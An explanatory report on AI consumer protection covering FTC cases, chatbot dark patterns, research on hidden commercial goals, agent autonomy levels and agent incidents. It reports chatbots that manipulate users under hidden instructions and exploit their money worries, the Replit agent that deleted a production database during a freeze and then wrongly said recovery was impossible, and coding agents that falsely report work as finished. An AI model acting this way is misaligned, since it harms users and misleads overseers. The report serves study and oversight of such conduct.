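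The dollar amounts are also a poor guide to how seriously regulators take false claims about AI. Air AI's $18 million judgment is about 93 times DoNotPay's payment, but the case was largely about promised earnings and refunds, which got sellers into legal trouble long before chatbots existed. Frankfurt Kurnit places it in a wider FTC campaign against such promises. The same scheme selling vending machines could have faced many of the same charges. DoNotPay's case was almost entirely about what its software could do, and the company will end up paying nearly four times as much as Air AI's operators.

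In December 2025 the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The order had banned Rytr from offering a feature that generated customer reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says the original complaint never showed a violation. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with the tool, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The FTC also cited the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told it to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy describes this as the first time the agency had acted on that instruction.

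The decision to clear Rytr cites DoNotPay as the kind of enforcement that will continue, so it isn't a retreat from such cases. Rytr was accused of supplying a tool that others might misuse, not of exaggerating what the tool could do. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, dissented from the Rytr order in 2024, arguing that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers, but he was on the commission that approved the DoNotPay order 5–0. The reversal does show that a commission with new members can undo an order within a year or so.

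### Case by case, or too late

The FTC has a practical argument for dealing with companies one at a time. It used to send identical demands for evidence to whole industries, and concluded in its 1984 statement that these demands cost everyone a great deal and achieved little more than individual requests. The advertiser holds the relevant evidence, and how much is enough depends on the product. A duty to have a reasonable basis for claims applies to new products too, while a fixed test for "AI lawyers" written in 2023 might already be out of date. Sellers also had some warning from the FTC. Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check* describes an agency blog post that told advertisers to ask themselves whether they were exaggerating what their AI product could do.

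The duty applies before the advertisement appears, but enforcement can begin years afterwards. California's State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened an investigation into DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, the company's chief executive promised to stop calling the service the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC found that the company was still using the phrase in 2023, including after it told the Bar that June that it had removed it. The FTC announced its own complaint in September 2024 and issued the final order the following January, more than three years after the Bar opened its investigation. The FTC rarely makes these investigations public before it finishes them, so customers can keep subscribing with no sign that anything is wrong.

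A DoNotPay subscriber paying $36 every two months may not have lost much from the delay, unless a bad document did some damage. Air AI's customers had far more at stake. The company had been selling since at least February 2023, and the FTC sued in August 2025, a year after O'Donnell had told customers that the money was gone. Earlier action might have saved some of it, and would at least have spared the people who bought licences in that last year. Case-by-case enforcement works reasonably well when a company will still exist to obey an order, but it helps customers much less when the company is spending their deposits.

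## Chatbots that pursue aims they do not state

According to the FTC, Air AI's software often couldn't do the job it was sold for. A chatbot can also do its job well while working partly for someone other than the user. For example, an airline's website assistant may answer every question clearly and still nudge customers towards whatever costs the airline least. Its stated role is to help customers, and they can't see that it has a second aim.

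A chatbot's unstated aim may be to sell a product, promote its maker's brand or keep the user talking. The company that trains the model can give it such an aim deliberately, or unintentionally by rewarding replies that keep people coming back. The business that deploys the model can also add one with a single sentence in the system prompt.

A *dark pattern* is a design that benefits the provider by leading users to make choices or hold beliefs they otherwise would not. The term comes from websites, where it covers tricks such as pre-ticked boxes and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which listed 37 such patterns in chatbot apps. The companion app Cute AI gives users who try to leave a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

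Anyone can take a screenshot of that button, but in a conversation the pressure lies in the wording, which changes with each user and message. When the researchers asked a Meta AI chatbot whether it would keep a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although the platform receives whatever users type. Perhaps nobody at Meta wrote or approved that sentence. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, point out that training data, objectives and prompts all shape a chatbot's reply, so often no single designer is responsible for it. They therefore define dark patterns in chatbots by their effect on users, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition avoids having to prove intent, but it also covers bad chatbot behavior that doesn't clearly benefit anyone.

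### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, an early attempt to measure the problem, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote example prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, then used language models to generate more, ending up with 660. They put each prompt once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, which produced 9,240 replies. Three of the tested models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged whether each reply showed the targeted behaviour.

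| Category | What counts | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | 1–76% |
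| Brand bias | Favouring the maker's own company or products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1–32% |

The prompts were meant to bring out dark patterns, so the 48% average across all six categories doesn't show how often they appear in ordinary chats. The categories also have rather little in common. User retention and brand bias obviously benefit the provider, but a summary that changes the meaning of a text may just be a bad summary, and it is hard to see who benefits from it.

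In the brand bias category, GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 64%, and Mistral 7B the lowest, at 1%. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their test can't establish that, since it examined the models' replies and not how they were built. A model could learn to rank ChatGPT first from the large amount of online text about ChatGPT. The judges weren't entirely neutral either, as the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias than the other two judges were.

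Newer models have since replaced all fourteen, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Kran and colleagues also couldn't systematically test the private system prompts that companies use in their chatbot products, so their results leave out any commercial instructions those prompts might contain.

### Giving a newer model something to sell

Jiang, Li and colleagues tested such instructions on 15 models, including several from 2026, in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026). They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether an airline customer should take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They first asked each model to choose 20 times without any commercial goal, and kept only the decisions on which it clearly preferred one option. Then they added an instruction to get the customer to take the other option. If the model then recommended that option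 more often, the instruction was probably the cause.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the instruction to some extent. The nine open-source models pushed the business's option in 54% of replies when given a goal, compared with 14% without one. Google's Gemini models pushed it in 87% to 91% of replies when given the goal. OpenAI's models varied widely. GPT-4.1-mini pushed the business's option in 67% of replies and GPT-5.4-mini in 31%, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% under every version of the instruction.

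A shop is entitled to have its assistant recommend the shop's products, and customers on an airline's website may expect some bias towards the airline. Jiang and colleagues were more concerned with models that use a customer's troubles as a sales argument. Each customer's message included a sentence such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or its opposite. The researchers then measured how often the model used that sentence as a reason to take the business's option. If $e$ is the share of replies that did so, the effect of being short of money is

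$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, short}} - e_{\text{no goal, short}}) - (e_{\text{goal, comfortable}} - e_{\text{no goal, comfortable}}).$$

As an invented example, suppose the goal raises the share from 2% to 20% for customers who are short of money, and from 1% to 9% for those who aren't. The effect is 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second rise removes whatever effect the goal has on all customers.

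Across the open-source models, the real effect was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety, compared with 21.6 and 19.4 for the newest Gemini model. In the airline example, one model recommended the refund all 20 times before it had the goal. Once it had the goal, it told a customer with very little money that "considering how tight things are right now" they should take the voucher, which was worth $270 less. Twelve of the 15 models used money worries or distress in this way. GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse with money worries, and advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

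The study used imaginary customers who each sent only one message, so it measures what models write, not what people do. Two other language models judged the replies, and they agreed much less often about exploitation than about whether a reply pushed an option at all. But when the two judges agreed with each other and two human annotators agreed with each other, the judges' labels matched the humans' 96% of the time.

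Jiang and colleagues also trained software to detect the behaviour. Given the customer's message and the reply, their best detector could tell an exploitative push from an ordinary one with 83% accuracy. Other detectors could usually tell whether a push came from a business's instruction or from the model itself, but not when the business also told the model to hide the goal. On those replies, detectors trained only on open sales pitches did barely better than chance with models they hadn't seen. Two people who judged 50 such replies got 56% and 66% right. So when a business hides its goal, an outsider can often tell that a reply exploits a customer but can't show that the business asked for it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their commercial goals so that auditors could look them up.

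### What users notice and what they accept

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 short scenarios drawn from real incidents. Each scenario had two replies to the same request, one with a dark pattern and one without. The interviewers asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, but didn't tell participants that one was manipulative.

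Participants readily noticed replies that broke a clear social rule or promoted a product. In one scenario, a user asked what colour of light would help them fall asleep, and the chatbot added product recommendations, including a $129.99 bedside device. Of the 34 participants, 31 called this manipulative. The same number objected to a role-play that turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and 29 objected to a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor.

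Participants were less likely to notice behaviour that resembled good manners. Only 17 spotted excessive flattery, and 19 spotted an answer that was much longer than necessary. Some took the long answer for thoroughness. In another scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise heart-warming until she thought about the more careful reply beside it.

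These counts are rough because the paper's totals conflict. It reports that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases, or 83%, but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%. It gives the number who recognised flattery as 17 in one place and 25 in another. The higher figures may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the pattern.

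In 57 of the 310 cases where people recognised a pattern, they still preferred the manipulative reply. Some enjoyed the flattery even though they didn't quite believe it. Only one of the 31 people who noticed the product recommendations preferred the reply that contained them. It is hard to say that flattery has harmed an adult who recognises it and likes it anyway, though it may later hurt someone who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan.

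Participants also disagreed about whom to blame. For the false counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Some thought that disclaimers put the company in a "grey area". Earlier research, by contrast, found that users overwhelmingly blame the business for ordinary dark patterns on websites. A company may therefore escape some of the blame for a manipulative design if it is part of a chatbot.

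#### Shopping for a book

The people in those interviews had been asked to look for manipulation and could compare a manipulative reply with a neutral one, but a shopper sees only one reply and is thinking about what to buy. In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

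Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
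| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Chatting by itself made little difference, but people whose chatbot had instructions to persuade them picked sponsored books nearly three times as often as people who used the search page. Only 22.3% of the people who used that chatbot noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% when it was also instructed to hide its persuasion. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, though it still worked on many people.

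The chatbots seldom lied, so a shopper who checked every sentence for accuracy could have found nothing wrong. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and they attached more caveats to the unsponsored books. These caveats, and flat descriptions of those books, were better predictors than praise of a shopper choosing a sponsored book. The models determined when each tactic was used, so this correlation doesn't prove which tactic worked.

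Salvi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how often participants chose sponsored books between the chatbot with labels and the one without. Labels may still have an effect, since the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. The comparison is also less certain because the two groups took part in separate experiments about two weeks apart. But even with a warning at the start and a label beside each promoted book, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored one.

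Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and the persuaded ones kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But more than 60% of every group took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, which suggests that most people didn't care much about their choice. People might resist more when choosing a mortgage. They might also have more to lose, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and probably suited readers as well as the others did.

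An experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) comes closer to showing harm. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, people consulted GPT-4o-based advisers with a hidden objective, and their odds of choosing the worse of the available options rose five- to eightfold. (If someone starts with a 20% chance of choosing badly, a fivefold rise in the odds raises that chance to 56%.) Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

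### What a product page leaves out

A seller can also steer people before the conversation starts, through the page where they choose a chatbot. OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024 to offer customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, to people who paid $20 a month. In *Expertise Fog on the GPT Store*, Wolfe and Hiniker examined how the store's pages described the chatbots' abilities.

OpenAI made 17 GPTs itself. Many had names that suggested expertise, such as Math Mentor, and descriptions in the first person, as though the chatbot had written them. Their pages listed the author only as "ChatGPT", with no information about who had built the chatbot, what data it used or why it would do better than ordinary ChatGPT.

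Wolfe and Hiniker then searched the store for "legal", "medical" and "financial" and recorded the top ten results for each. The first legal result was Legal+, "your personal AI lawyer", with more than 10,000 conversations. The second medical result was described as a "friendly virtual doctor". Other results made more modest claims, such as a tutor for financial derivatives, so claiming a profession was not a condition of being listed in the store.

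A custom GPT needed only instructions. Unless the builder added documents or connections to other services, an "AI lawyer" was the same GPT-4 model that subscribers already had, plus those instructions, which another chatbot wrote by default. A subscriber with access to the instructions could have pasted them into ChatGPT and gotten much the same answers.

Wolfe and Hiniker call this *expertise fog*, meaning that the store presents something as an expert without establishing whether it has any expertise. Users can't easily check, because judging legal advice takes a lawyer, and people looking for an AI lawyer usually don't have one. Wolfe and Hiniker acknowledge that they couldn't judge the advice either, so their paper is evidence about how the store presents GPTs, not about the quality of the advice. They suggest that pages should disclose what a GPT contains, and that builders should test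 expert GPTs in their field. As for motive, they note that a store full of apparent specialists gives people more reason to subscribe than a single general chatbot does.

### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s proposed policy statement of July 2026 would treat some hidden aims as deception. It began with an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that the order gave the agency 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC took more than six months, then approved the proposal 2–0.

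AI companies have spent years telling people that their products aim to give the best and most reliable answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC cites this marketing as evidence that consumers reasonably expect these systems to aim for accuracy. A company that quietly gives its system a different objective therefore leaves consumers with a false belief, which the FTC prohibits under its ordinary test for deception.

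The theory concerns a company's aims, so it mostly doesn't cover honest mistakes, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) also reports. It is sensible to treat mistakes differently from deliberate deception, but a wrong answer can look the same in either case. The detection results suggest that if a company had told its chatbot to hide the goal, the FTC might need the company's internal instructions to tell the two apart.

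A company could avoid liability by disclosing the other objective. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the statement's opening paragraph, under which the company would have to make clear that it is putting different objectives ahead of those consumers asked for or would expect. A vague line about "personalised recommendations" would presumably not be enough. The book experiment gives reason to doubt how much even the clear notice the FTC proposes would protect people, since most participants who received a warning and saw labels still chose what the chatbot was promoting.

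The FTC's announcement of the proposal is about "ideological objectives", and its main example is a state law. Sponsored products aren't the proposal's focus, but its wording is broader. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes a passage about steering outputs towards "unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. An undisclosed instruction to promote one airline's voucher seems to fit that description at least as well as a political bias does.

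#### Colorado

The state law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. Colorado had repealed the original version before the proposal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), and its replacement dates from May 2026. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

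According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC objects that Colorado could hold AI companies liable when customers' use of their systems leads to discriminatory outcomes. A company might then alter its system's outputs to avoid liability, which the FTC would consider deceptive if the company didn't tell users. The FTC argues that federal law overrides, or *preempts*, state law where the two conflict.

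The FTC's position on disclosure weakens this argument. If a company can alter its outputs and avoid deception by clearly telling users, it can apparently comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC's policy. The FTC could reply that such a notice would drive customers away, or that the state law still frustrates the purpose of the federal one, but either claim is harder to show than a direct contradiction. A policy statement also can't settle the matter, because it is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out.

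#### Support and criticism

Part of the proposal is fairly uncontroversial. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the FTC that the ban on deceptive practices covers AI products, and cites DoNotPay among the cases that applied the ban. If a company sells a product as an impartial adviser and secretly takes money to tilt the advice, few people would argue that this is acceptable because the product is a chatbot.

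Critics mainly object to the FTC's assumptions about accuracy. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the NCLC, which represents low-income consumers, accuses the FTC of assuming that any attempt to correct bias makes a system less accurate. If a hiring system underrates qualified women, correcting that bias should improve its predictions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), argues that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Many questions, such as which of 5,500 novels to read next, have no accurate answer for a system to depart from, but a reader would still want to know that a publisher had paid for the recommendation.

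Fentonmiller (2026), writing for Techdirt, also objects to the proposal on constitutional grounds, as EFF has. He says it doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer, and argues that it ignores Supreme Court decisions protecting new media, including one that gave video games full First Amendment protection. That protection would help a company most if the FTC pursued it over the political slant of its answers. It would help a company with an undisclosed sponsor much less, since that company would face the same difficulty Tesla did in defending its advertising as free speech.

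The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC's notice in the Federal Register was still a proposal at the end of August. The agency could bring a case over hidden sponsorship without a final version, since the existing ban on deception already covers what a seller leaves out.

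## Assistants that act as well as answer

The chatbots in the e-book experiment could persuade people to choose a sponsored book, but people still made the choice themselves. Many assistants can now also place the order, send an email, delete a file or publish a web page. A company can add these powers in an update without changing the product's name, because the word "assistant" can describe all of them. Users may then think the product only gives advice when it can also act for them.

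Asking the assistant what it can do doesn't always help. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how AI agents (AI systems that take actions through tools such as a browser or an email account) had handled people's tasks. One person's agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. The researchers found 204 reports of agents misstating their own tools, about 3% of the failures they identified. People mostly post about things that surprise or annoy them, so these numbers don't show how often agents make this mistake.

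In a follow-up survey, experienced users rated this failure 1.8 out of 5 for seriousness, one of the lowest scores among the 23 types. That makes sense if users only have to send an email themselves. But a user who believes the agent can't send email also has no reason to check whether it has sent any.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by how much they leave to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. Suppose someone wants an assistant to arrange a weekend in Lisbon:

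| Level | The user's role | How the assistant arranges the trip |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and looks for flights. The assistant summarises hotel reviews when asked. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The assistant compares hotels while the user picks flights. The user can edit its plan or take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The assistant leads, and asks whether the user would rather stay in the old town or near the beach. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over. |
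| L4 | Approver | The assistant chooses the flights and hotel. It stops only when it needs a password, say, or consent to pay. |
| L5 | Observer | The assistant books everything. The user can read a log of what it is doing or switch it off. |

The names in the middle column describe the user, which can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers an older scale by Morris and colleagues, where level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI gives the advice.

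Feng and colleagues distinguish an assistant's autonomy level from its *agency*, which is what it has access to. In their example, an agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy, but its only tool is a calculator. An assistant with access to someone's bank account could have much more granted authority, even at L1. To judge what might go wrong, a user needs to know which actions the assistant can take and which of those it will take without asking.

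Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a very capable model consult the user before every step, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple job. So if an assistant starts paying for things without asking, it is probably because somebody decided to let it, not because the model became capable enough.

L4 depends heavily on the approvals working. A user who has approved thirty harmless steps may approve the next one without reading it. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues leave both problems open.

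### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied these levels to 30 prominent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Twelve were chat applications, five were agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields using public documents, websites and demos, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four products. They didn't test how the agents behaved, so an undocumented safeguard would look the same in the Index as a missing one.

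Most of the products operate at several levels. ChatGPT can answer a question at L1 and act on websites at L4 from the same interface. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate when a request will have consequences outside the chat. Someone who has spent months asking ChatGPT for recipes might reasonably expect "sort out dinner for Friday" to produce another recipe.

Browser agents run at L4 to L5 and give users little chance to step in once a task has started. Business platforms often change level between setup and use. An employee building an agent with HubSpot's Breeze works at L1 to L3, but the finished agent can run at L5, starting by itself when a customer record changes.

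Feng and colleagues think "copilot" is an apt name for L1 products, which stay in the background until the user calls on them. But Microsoft Copilot Studio is one of six business platforms in the Index whose agents often run at L3 to L5 after deployment, with no human involved while they carry out a task. The employee who built such an agent presumably knows this, but coworkers who see only the word "Copilot" may not.

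The products also differ in their *approval gates*, the points at which an agent must get a person's consent before continuing. ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive steps such as checkout. Some agents for programmers ask before they edit a file or run a command, while several browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, proceeds without such gates once the user has given it a task. Four of the 30 products, including Breeze, run autonomously with no documented way for users to stop them.

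For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation of whether the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing it, which goes further than their evidence, since some may disclose it without any document saying so. The evidence is firmer for the six agents that explicitly identify themselves to websites in the same way as an ordinary Chrome browser. (Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.)

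Companies publish even less about safety. The Index has eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact for each product, and 135 of the 240 fields had no public information. Business platforms had 66% of their fields empty, browser agents 60% and chat applications 44%. So companies publish less about the agents that run with the least supervision than about chat applications. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields.

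These counts describe the products at the end of 2025. A single update can add or remove an approval gate, so the counts are better evidence of how little companies documented then than of what any particular agent does now.

### When people want an agent to ask first

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how successful it had been, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings.

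| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right files to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The task was to have OpenClaw send an email. Afterwards, all 20 students mentioned that it had sent the message without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text, in case something needed adding or removing. The student's instruction couldn't have included approval of the text, because it hadn't been written yet.

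Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that people accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their authorisation. A milder form also appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had written a file to their folder. One complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file.

The importance of the task doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers considered the assignment check the highest-stakes task, but it was the one where students least wanted the agent to ask first. In that task, OpenClaw only identified the files, and the students could look at them before submitting anything. The email went to someone else, and the students couldn't take it back. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that this combination matters most, but acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

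The email task also had the lowest success rating, so weaker emails may explain some of the lost trust. They are a less convincing explanation for the 4.65, because all 20 students objected to the missing confirmation.

The sample was small and unusually technical, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The students also used a version of one agent that sent emails without a preview, so they were partly reacting to that design. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be more cautious, and real emails to provoke stronger reactions than messages to a test account. They may be right about people who understand what the agent can do, but less technical users may not realise that it can send an email until it has sent one.

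Previews also have problems. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent drew up a plan, then carried it out step by step. People who took part in these stages could repair a poor plan or correct a mistake, which could improve the result. But taking part didn't bring their trust into line with whether the agent had got the task right. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests this may be because the agent's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions. Previews may work better for single actions than for whole projects, because a short email is easier to judge than a plan with many steps.

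### The deletion of SaaStr's database

Replit sells a service for *vibe coding*, in which people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Replit billed itself as "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of a manager with no coding skills who had built software with it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, but most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

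#### What the agent had been told

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent was not to change the live system. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had directions to show all proposed changes before implementing them. SaaStr's own account counts eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. (The Register places Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings beside a different episode, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.)

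#### What it did

When some of its database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. The database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July.

Lemkin had forbidden changes, so the agent exceeded its authority, but nothing in the software stopped it. At the time, Replit's apps used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr's team writes that it had never imagined the two would share a database. Without knowing it, the team had been relying on written instructions alone to protect the data.

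#### What it then claimed

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune (2025), and gave panic as the reason. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question and it isn't a record of what led to the commands.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. It claimed that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, didn't cover databases, and that the agent had destroyed every version of this database. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said rollbacks cover database changes.

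SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The statement may have been a confident guess. Either way, it could have done Lemkin more harm than the deletion itself, which he could undo only if he didn't believe the agent. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

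#### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. According to SaaStr, the company also gave the agent access to Replit's internal documentation so that it could describe recovery options correctly. Replit's guide to vibe coding now describes separate Plan and Build modes, and a rollback screen with a checkbox for the database. According to Replit's page on development and production, the live database opens as read-only in the tool for viewing data.

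The separation is probably the most useful change, because it limits what the agent can reach by default, whether or not the agent follows instructions. The planning mode would have let Lemkin ask questions safely, but SaaStr doubts that it truly enforces a freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that services like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. He added that the agent had broken another one seconds after he posted this.

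Larger companies' agents have overstepped too. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

### False reports of finished work

An unfinished job that an agent reports as finished is harder to notice than a missing database like Lemkin's. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using logs of real conversations between programmers and agents to compare what an agent reported with what it had done.

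In one case published in November 2026, a programmer wanted an agent to update a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a shared piece of software. The agent combined the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The programmer questioned this because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent uploaded the work again under another name, but the conflicts remained. Eventually it found that it had been sending the changes to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. It then uploaded them to that copy and checked that they had arrived.

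The tests and the first upload were real, which made the report more convincing. In another case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version.

Yang and colleagues also randomly sampled 435 work reports and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true by luck. The 37% therefore measures how often a programmer would have been wrong to treat the whole report as established, and some of those reports would have done no harm.

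In a separate set of cases, a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted a problem. Of the 339 claims classified from these cases, 69% overstated what the agent had accomplished. Resolving a case took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only the problems that someone noticed, and unnoticed ones may have caused more trouble.

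Agents also leave work out without mentioning it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents required to review a set of files left at least one unopened in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Even the lowest rate would mean about 40% of all runs ended this way. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in the runs where they overclaimed.

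Users seem to know that they can miss such problems. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, the failures they rated most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. These included false reports of completed actions. Many of the ratings were for failures the respondent had only imagined, so they are better evidence of what users worry about than of what they would miss. One participant said they routinely check the code changes rather than trust the agent's summary.

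That takes time, and people often use agents to avoid that work. Software can do some of the checking if it has the agent's log as well as its report. Yang and colleagues gave both to GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. When they added guidance based on the errors they had already catalogued, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one false alarm, it flagged a report that installing some software had created a particular file. The file hadn't been there before and the installation had succeeded, but the agent had never looked in the folder afterwards.

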